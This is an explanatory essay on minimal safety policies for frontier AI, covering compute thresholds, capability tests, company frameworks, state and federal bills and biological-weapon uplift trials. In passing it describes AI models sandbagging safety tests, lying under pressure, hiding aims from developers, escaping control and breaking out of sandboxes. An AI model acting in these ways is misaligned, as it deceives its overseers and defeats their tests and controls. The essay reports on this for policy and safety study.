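# Minimal safety policies for frontier AI: small sets of tests that labs can meet

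## Frontier models, safety tests and the rules that refer to them

A minimal safety policy for frontier AI requires developers of the most capable AI models to run a short list of tests for catastrophic dangers and to act on the results. It places no requirements on other AI development. The idea grew out of safety documents that AI companies began to publish voluntarily in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of it into law.

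A minimal safety policy settles in advance, for every company it covers, part of what must be shown about a new model before customers can use it. OpenAI made that decision itself, under its own rules, for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey of company safety documents, cites OpenAI's finding that the models behind such tools, before any safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had to decide whether this finding called for protections and how to tell if those protections worked.

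Few companies and testers are involved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading labs, and their competitors include xAI and Meta. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI models can do and helped invent the company safety documents it now surveys. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tests mainly for deception, such as a model hiding its aims from its developer. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests leading models for severe risks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025.

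### Which models count as frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential early paper on the term, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that the proposal would regulate.

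The word "could" matters in that definition because a regulator has to say who must run the tests before anyone knows the results, so the category cannot depend on dangers already found. The definition also leaves out narrow systems, such as a model that only searches for toxic molecules, because the authors thought more targeted rules would suit them better. The authors conceded that their wording was too loose for a statute and suggested starting with models that take a very large amount of computing power to train.

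Legislators followed that suggestion. Training computation is the total number of operations that go into making a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that meets a policy's size thresholds is a covered developer under that policy.

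Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. That run took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site had the capacity for 23 runs of that size every month. At that rate, the site could reach the European threshold in about fifteen hours and the Californian one in about six days.

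The first model known to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections are very uncertain, with estimates for 2027 ranging from about 10 to 80. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including many that are no longer at the frontier.

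The figures are rough. Many developers do not publish their training computation, and when Epoch AI infers it from a model's test scores, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Computation is also an imperfect guide to danger, since better data or algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Its advantage is that a developer can work it out before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

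### Two kinds of test

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could do something that would enable a catastrophe. In the ideal test for biological weapons, researchers would give determined people without relevant training some basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so real tests approximate parts of it. In some, volunteers carry out laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Most are much simpler and check whether the model can answer hard questions in biology or chemistry.

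A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, regardless of what it is able to do. One example in xAI's framework is MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. To release a model, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50 percent. xAI also checks how often a model answers forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and requires a rate below 5 percent. This is also a behaviour test, although its subject is weapons, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give the answer.

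Some dangers call for tests of both ability and inclination. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use, and describes it as involving both.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, judged from test results, at which a policy requires specified safeguards. Companies set different thresholds. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets Amazon's if, compared with other public research and tools such as internet search, it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon. The same model could cross one of these thresholds but not the other.

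Developers can start using a model internally well before they release it, and it can be dangerous then too. Thieves could steal the model, or it could get around the staff who oversee it. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, but it separately requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

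### If-then commitments

Most current policies link tests to safeguards through if-then commitments, a term Holden Karnofsky used in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until it is. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it, so he writes as an advocate, though he is frank about its limits.

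In its main example, the "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky suggests an attacker with a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a better than one-in-ten chance of succeeding.

The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

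Legislators who disagree about how soon a model this dangerous will arrive can still vote for the same rule. Suppose one expects it within a year and another doubts it will arrive in the next thirty. If the first is right, a model will soon cross the test's threshold and the safeguards will come into force. If the second is right, companies will pay for some testing every year and very little else.

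People who doubt the danger and people who fear it still have to agree that a model with this ability would need the safeguards, and that the test can recognise such a model. The test is the weakest part of the bargain, because false alarms impose needless safeguards on those who doubted the danger, while a missed dangerous model leaves those who feared it without the protection they wanted. Developers can leave a margin by acting when a model comes near the threshold, but a wider margin means more false alarms. Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that people who think the risk is huge and imminent may find the whole approach too permissive. The essay also limits the method to dangers that society can prevent in advance. The method is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

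Companies have so far found these commitments easier to write than to keep. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Karnofsky led the 2026 revision, which dropped that commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), he explained that the first aim had been to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this needed only a standard that would be embarrassing to miss.

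In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund set out the company's two reasons for the change. A developer that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. And because crossing a threshold triggered heavy burdens, Anthropic had a motive under the old policy not to admit that a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it less negatively, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because earlier versions already contained an escape clause. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised regular public risk reports. Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is that rivals are free to race ahead, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind them all.

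### What the published frameworks contain

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not yet done so. METR's survey found nine common elements among the frameworks.

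| Element | What it covers | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on what users can get from the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop work on a model | 8 |
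| Full elicitation | Effort to get the model's best performance in tests | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the framework itself changes | 12 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards and some form of oversight. Fewer include the parts that an if-then commitment depends on. METR finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so these frameworks lack a defined "if". Five of the twelve companies don't commit to full elicitation, and without it a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities.

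The count also records only whether a framework mentions a subject, not how well the company handles it. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, whereas most of the others cover mass-casualty weapons. The dangers that the twelve frameworks mention most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's entry describes the version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

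### Catastrophic and existential risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

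Existential risk is far larger, and means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many people who work on AI safety care about it most, but the laws use the smaller category, and there are good practical reasons for this. Officials can count deaths and dollars. Governments already plan for disasters of the smaller kind, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's definition is consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan. Fines and incident reports also require a working state to survive the event. Finally, legislators can vote to prevent a billion-dollar cyberattack without having a view on extinction.

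The two categories overlap, since a model that escapes its developer's control is on the California list and is also the usual starting point of extinction scenarios. But the law puts an incident that kills 60 people and one that kills everyone under the same definition, and gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### Models and rules in December 2026

The strongest models now write complex software, prove mathematical theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's combined capabilities index in September 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra in software engineering. Dangerous abilities have also grown. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that the best models did not seem close to the weapons threshold. By the end of 2025, METR was reporting that current models could give detailed advice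 relevant to making a biological weapon.

Four kinds of rule apply to frontier models or may soon apply. The companies' voluntary frameworks came first. State laws followed. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Europe, the AI Act sets binding duties, and a code of practice gives developers one way to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, gave August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin. Bills before the US Congress would add national rules, but Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

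The state laws build on the voluntary documents. California requires a large developer to publish a framework covering its tests and thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. The developer must then follow its framework or face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

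## What makes a safety policy minimal

A minimal safety policy is the smallest set of duties that still achieves a stated purpose, so we can't judge whether a policy is minimal, or too small, until we know its purpose. For example, California lets developers choose their own tests, and whether that is enough depends on what the law is for. If a policy would still achieve its purpose without a particular duty, that duty is not part of the minimum.

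A safety policy needs the fewest requirements when its purpose is to inform the public. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now, because experts still disagree about how large the risks are and how to measure them. Such a policy has to make developers run tests and report the results honestly, with a penalty for lying. It doesn't need to set a pass mark or give officials the power to block a release.

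A policy may be able to deter carelessness without requiring tests, as long as careless companies face consequences. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed making companies liable for damage done by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) if the companies had designed them recklessly. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he predicted that developers would then give more attention to how they train these systems. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

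To stop a dangerous release, a policy needs a test that ends before the release, a stated result that counts as too dangerous, and blocking power, meaning legal authority to stop or reverse the release. If any of the three is missing, a dangerous model can be released. A policy with all three could still leave the public uninformed if officials kept the test results secret, so a legislator who also wants to inform the public has to provide for that too.

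### Five ways to be small

A safety policy can be minimal by covering few developers, addressing few risks, requiring few tests, imposing few other duties or giving officials narrow powers. These are separate choices, and many proposals are minimal in one respect but extensive in another.

The number of developers covered varies most. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover only companies spending more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research, and they count five to ten American firms at the frontier. They contrast this with House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments from AI developers, distributors and business users. They say a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

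Risks and tests should be counted separately because one risk can call for several tests. For biological weapons, a developer might test a model with written questions, a laboratory trial with volunteers and an attempt to get past the model's refusals. Duties other than testing include publishing documents, reporting accidents and guarding the model's weights. Officials' powers range from requesting documents to imposing fines to stopping a release.

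The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July 2026, combines a short list of duties with a strong government power. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that developers of advanced systems would have to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

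### Small, weak, voluntary and light-touch

Two hypothetical laws show the difference between a small policy and a weak one. Under the One-Test Act, a developer must test whether its new model can coach novices through making a known pathogen. The novices work with a harmless substitute for the pathogen while a government inspector watches. If novices with the model do much better than novices without it, the regulator can block the release until the developer's safeguards prevent such help.

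Under the Forty Disclosures Act, a developer must publish forty documents on subjects including its training data, board structure and test methods. Nobody checks them, and there is no penalty for a false or missing document. A developer could meet all forty duties and still release a model that the One-Test Act would have stopped, and it would probably spend more on paperwork than under the One-Test Act. Journalists and researchers might learn something from the documents, but requiring more of them would not enable the Forty Disclosures Act to stop a release.

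A minimal policy can be voluntary or binding. Whether a policy is voluntary depends on who can change it. A company's own framework can be long and strict and still be voluntary, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

"Light-touch" usually describes a view about when the law should step in. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Truth on the Market, 2026), an article about a framework for federal AI policy, quotes Kristian Stout praising an approach that rests on existing legal doctrines and is "focused on harms rather than speculative risks". A dangerous-capability test looks for a harm that nobody has yet suffered, so the One-Test Act is not light-touch by Stout's standard, even though it contains only one test.

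### Triggers and obligations

Every rule of this kind has a trigger and an obligation. The trigger may be the size of the company, the computation used to train a model, or a test result. The obligation may be to do something, such as run a test or report an accident, or to hold back until something else has happened, such as an outside team trying and failing to break the model's safeguards. The if-then commitments in company frameworks are rules whose trigger is a test result.

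Most proposals link two such rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes training computation as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to assess the model, and whether further duties apply depends on the result.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that applying the law directly to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Linking two rules removes part of this problem, because every developer above a certain size must test, whatever it expects to find. But a bad result still has drawbacks for the developer, so it may test half-heartedly.

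Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that computation is a good filter. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Lawyers would also have to settle whether training includes the computation used in a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on a company's annual spending, because spending changes more slowly than training methods and is easier for legislators to follow.

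### Prescribing the test, the result or the plan

Legislators can specify the test a developer must run or the result it must reach, or they can require it to have a plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, draw this distinction for regulation in general. Technology-based rules govern what a firm does, performance-based rules govern the results, and management-based rules govern how the firm plans. Regulators need different knowledge for each type of rule.

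| What the law prescribes | Example for frontier AI | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The method (technology-based) | Run this biology test in this way before release | Which test works for every developer, and for how long |
| The result (performance-based) | No release if the model helps novices by more than a set amount | How to measure the danger, or something closely tied to it, at a reasonable cost |
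| The plan (management-based) | Write a safety framework and follow it | What a good plan contains, and whether the developer is carrying it out |

Prescribing a method works well when firms are similar and their technology is stable, while prescribing a result works well when the government can easily measure results. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for requiring plans is strongest when neither condition holds. Frontier AI fits that description because training methods change quickly and regulators cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, so they have to rely on test scores.

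Meat inspection shows how a safety plan can work. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Plants do not need advance approval for their plans, but the department can inspect their records and take its own samples. A regulator that only read AI companies' documents would have no independent check.

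Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to work out when a law must compel firms to make plans, carry them out, or both. Let C be a firm's cost of making a plan. Let M be its net gain from carrying the plan out, which it learns only after planning, and let E(M) be the gain it expects beforehand. Without a law, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero.

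If planning looks too expensive but M is positive, the law only has to require planning. Massachusetts, for example, required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If M is negative, a firm follows its plan only when the expected penalty for ignoring it exceeds the loss from carrying it out. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the hardest one, in which firms will neither plan nor carry out a plan unless the law makes them.

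Frontier AI probably belongs in that category, at least for safeguards that delay a major release. California accordingly requires developers to write a framework and follow it. But its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties, so the fine alone may not outweigh the cost of a delay.

Enforcing plans also gives firms a reason to leave out measures that would help the public but cost the firms money. Similarly, an AI developer bound by its own framework has a reason to make few promises, or vague ones. A law that relies on plans therefore needs some minimum standard for what they contain.

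That standard can be written as a specific rule or a broader principle. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what the speed limit allows, and the police can enforce it easily, but rules can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle, such as the instruction to drive reasonably, adapts to new conditions but is harder to enforce. A regulator needs expertise up front to write a rule, whereas with a principle it needs that expertise every time it judges what a company did.

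Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers apply them, urgently building government expertise, and moving towards rules over time. They assume the risks are poorly understood and changing fast. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

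A fixed list of tests is closer to a rule, so their advice counts partly against it, but they allow for some rules from the beginning. For example, a law could require a biology test before every release and leave the method to the developer's plan.

In September 2026, US senators were discussing a draft law based on the principle that AI developers should take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were doing so, and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Under such a law, the auditors would matter more than the wording, because without them each developer would decide for itself what was reasonable.

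### Where the minimum lies

The least demanding position is that developers should publish their frameworks and follow them. Its premise is that developers understand the dangers best, and that publicity and their own written promises will keep them careful. OpenAI, which such a law would regulate, took the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a starting point in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that one part of the company's blueprint would write those state laws into federal law.

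Another argument for this position is political. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. This is evidence about what legislators will pass, but it does not show that the modest laws make anyone safer.

A more cautious position adds an outside review to the developer's own tests. Its supporters trust developers to run the tests but not to judge the results, and they expect independent experts to notice what a company has missed or played down. Licensed assessors would have this role under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026. The position also depends on there being enough qualified assessors and on someone acting on a bad report.

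Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, rejects both assumptions. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written in the summer of 2026, it argues that a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist. It also says that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, with no outside standard to prevent it. From this record ARI derives six minimum conditions for a federal law:

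1. Developers advise on safety standards but do not set them alone.
2. The standards are mandatory, and the government has the final say over them and penalises violations.
3. Models undergo substantive testing before they reach the public, developers publish the results, and testing continues after release.
4. The law sets out a fair procedure for restricting, pausing or prohibiting a model in the most serious cases.
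5. Independent examiners check that developers meet the standards, and the government does this work until a private market develops.
6. Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and not at all unless it meets the other five conditions.

The fourth condition responds to events in June 2026, when, according to ARI, the Trump administration in effect kept Anthropic from freely releasing its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI says the administration acted without stated criteria. If a government can block a release without publishing what triggers a block, a developer cannot know in advance what would make a model acceptable.

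ARI uses "minimum" to mean the least it would accept in a federal law, which may be more than the smallest policy that does one particular job. For instance, the condition on state law is there to keep a weak federal law from overriding stronger state ones, and would not help anyone find a dangerous model.

The group's detailed design, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), covers few developers but would give them many duties. It applies only to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. The government would set a minimum standard for the frameworks, and its examiners would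 check whether each framework met the standard and whether the developer followed it. Developers would also report every three months on how far they had automated their own research. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

A government gate goes further in one respect, by making the government's own tests a condition of release. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed one in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for every system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A company that released a system without complying would pay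 at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The senators assume that officials need to see the evidence themselves before Congress can write good rules. In a letter that Solender obtained a year later (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), they pressed for a vote and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

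However, the bill sets no pass mark. A developer could take part fully, receive a report of grave dangers, and release the model anyway. An energy secretary might try to delay a release by declaring that the company had not finished taking part, but the bill gives no explicit power to block a model because of its results. Although the bill bans untested releases, it is mainly a policy for informing the government. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data for future decisions, and the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days.

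It also covers a broad range of risks, including weapons, loss of control, and damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Daniel Ho of Stanford has urged lawmakers to combine testing before release with reports of harm afterwards. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the bill has no standing system for such reports.

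The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, maintains that only an international halt is enough. Its researchers have a different goal, which is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and training GPT-4 took about 21 times as many operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

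This position rests on the premises that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values. If both are true, testing a finished model is too late, because once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and that requires more intrusive measures. Someone who believes that tests on today's models will give enough warning can accept a gate or a set of standards instead.

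Although the treaty is by far the most sweeping of these proposals, Scher and colleagues defend its main parts as necessary. For example, they would restrict research because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and a limit on computation alone would no longer prevent its training. They also considered a stricter plan, in which governments would decommission existing AI chips, but chose to leave the chips running under monitoring so that people could keep using current AI.

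## Which dangers a short list of tests should cover

A policy that relies on tests has to name the dangers developers must test for. Each added danger takes time and money to test, and some are so hard to measure that the results would not help anyone decide what to do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for a US law that the company would itself have to obey, lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and the automation of research and development. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

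### Criteria for listing a danger

Anthropic chose dangers that frontier models could plausibly enable in the near term and whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse. A policy that depends on tests must also choose dangers that testers can measure, and for which the result can change what a developer or a government does.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) used similar criteria to choose six "tripwire capabilities", abilities that would justify strong and possibly costly safeguards. He offered the list as a starting point for debate. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

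Karnofsky looked for dangers severe enough to have a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing it more than $10 billion. Even the lower figure is ten times the property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. He also allowed for society's response. For example, AI-assisted fraud could cause losses at first, but banks would improve their fraud detection, perhaps with the same AI, and might keep the total damage fairly low. This allowance covers part of what Anthropic means by harm that is difficult to reverse, since banks can refund customers but nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread or a model that thieves have copied.

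Karnofsky judged what might arrive soon mostly by considering abilities that some people already have. He pictured the model as a remote worker that can write code, make plans and talk to people online, but cannot do work in person. He left out some dangers because tests for other dangers would give early warning of them.

For testability, Karnofsky asked whether an ability was clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of it that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. An easier test is useful if a model would have to pass it to pass the limit eval. Failing the easier test is then evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so developers can use easier tests to decide when they need a full one. A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to cause the harm in the real world. But testers would have no practical way left to find out,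 so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real.

His last criterion is the cost and speed of the safeguard. Developers can adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as a danger seems plausible, without waiting for a test result. A test is more useful when the safeguard is expensive or takes years to prepare, such as protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service.

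| Tripwire capability | Suggested limit eval |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Raising several state weapons programmes of moderate means to the level of top experts | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally require top experts |
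| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable new software flaws | Researchers who look for flaws use the model, and testers see whether they find many more |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
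| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speeding up AI progress | The model attempts realistic research tasks, and the developer tracks whether progress accelerates |

Persuasion meets some of these criteria but is a poor fit for a short list. Researchers can measure it in a controlled experiment, but Karnofsky found the damage hard to quantify, and the right response is unclear. If labs banned the use of AI for political persuasion, only people who steal models or break the rules might have it, so in some cases the best response might be to let everyone use AI this way. Neither Anthropic's list nor OpenAI's includes persuasion.

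Loss of control has no separate row. Karnofsky treats protection against "rogue" AI mainly as a safeguard that developers would need once a model could automate AI research. He mentions the ability to evade oversight only as a possible later addition.

### Biological weapons

A model could help many more people make a known biological weapon, a level of ability Anthropic calls CB-1, or help a capable team design a new one, which it calls CB-2. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the testing report published with the model), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

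The cheapest tests are question sets that a computer can grade. They show whether a model knows the relevant science and can reason about it, and developers can repeat them for every new version. In expert red teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge whether its advice would work. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. If 8 of 20 people with the model write a workable plan and 2 of 20 without it do, the uplift is 30 percentage points, or a factor of four. Anthropic used automated tests, expert red teaming and two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

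Karnofsky also suggests a trial in which a human expert advises novices remotely in place of the model. This would show how much a model as good as the expert could help them, before such a model exists.

Anthropic ran an exercise aimed at the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

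However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant literature and overstated the novelty of small changes to existing work. These scores are better evidence about danger than the time savings, because an attacker needs a plan that works. The time savings are also uncertain because they come from participants' opinions and graders' estimates rather than from a comparison group.

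Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed the decision. Anthropic's models have been getting closer to the threshold. In 2026, the company said its judgment on novel weapons was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The tests have also sometimes lagged behind the models. When MCNAIR reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test for novel weapons it knew of was from May 2026.

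The lower threshold has clearer consequences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells the same model in two versions. Fable 5.2, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model. Organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

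Developers then need to test whether such safeguards work. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gave it a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk questions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99 percent of the harmless questions but refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. These rates do not show how much the model's answers to high-risk questions could help an attacker.

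Most biological tests measure a model's advice, but causing harm also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. A laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in is much closer to the real task than a set of questions, though it is slow and expensive. Even a perfect trial would measure the danger only under current conditions. Karnofsky points out that effective controls on DNA synthesis could reduce the risk without any change in the model.

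### Offensive cyber operations

Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some other dangers. He cited NotPetya, a 2017 attack that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. He feared that such attacks could become much more common if AI produced new ways into computer systems faster than defenders could close them.

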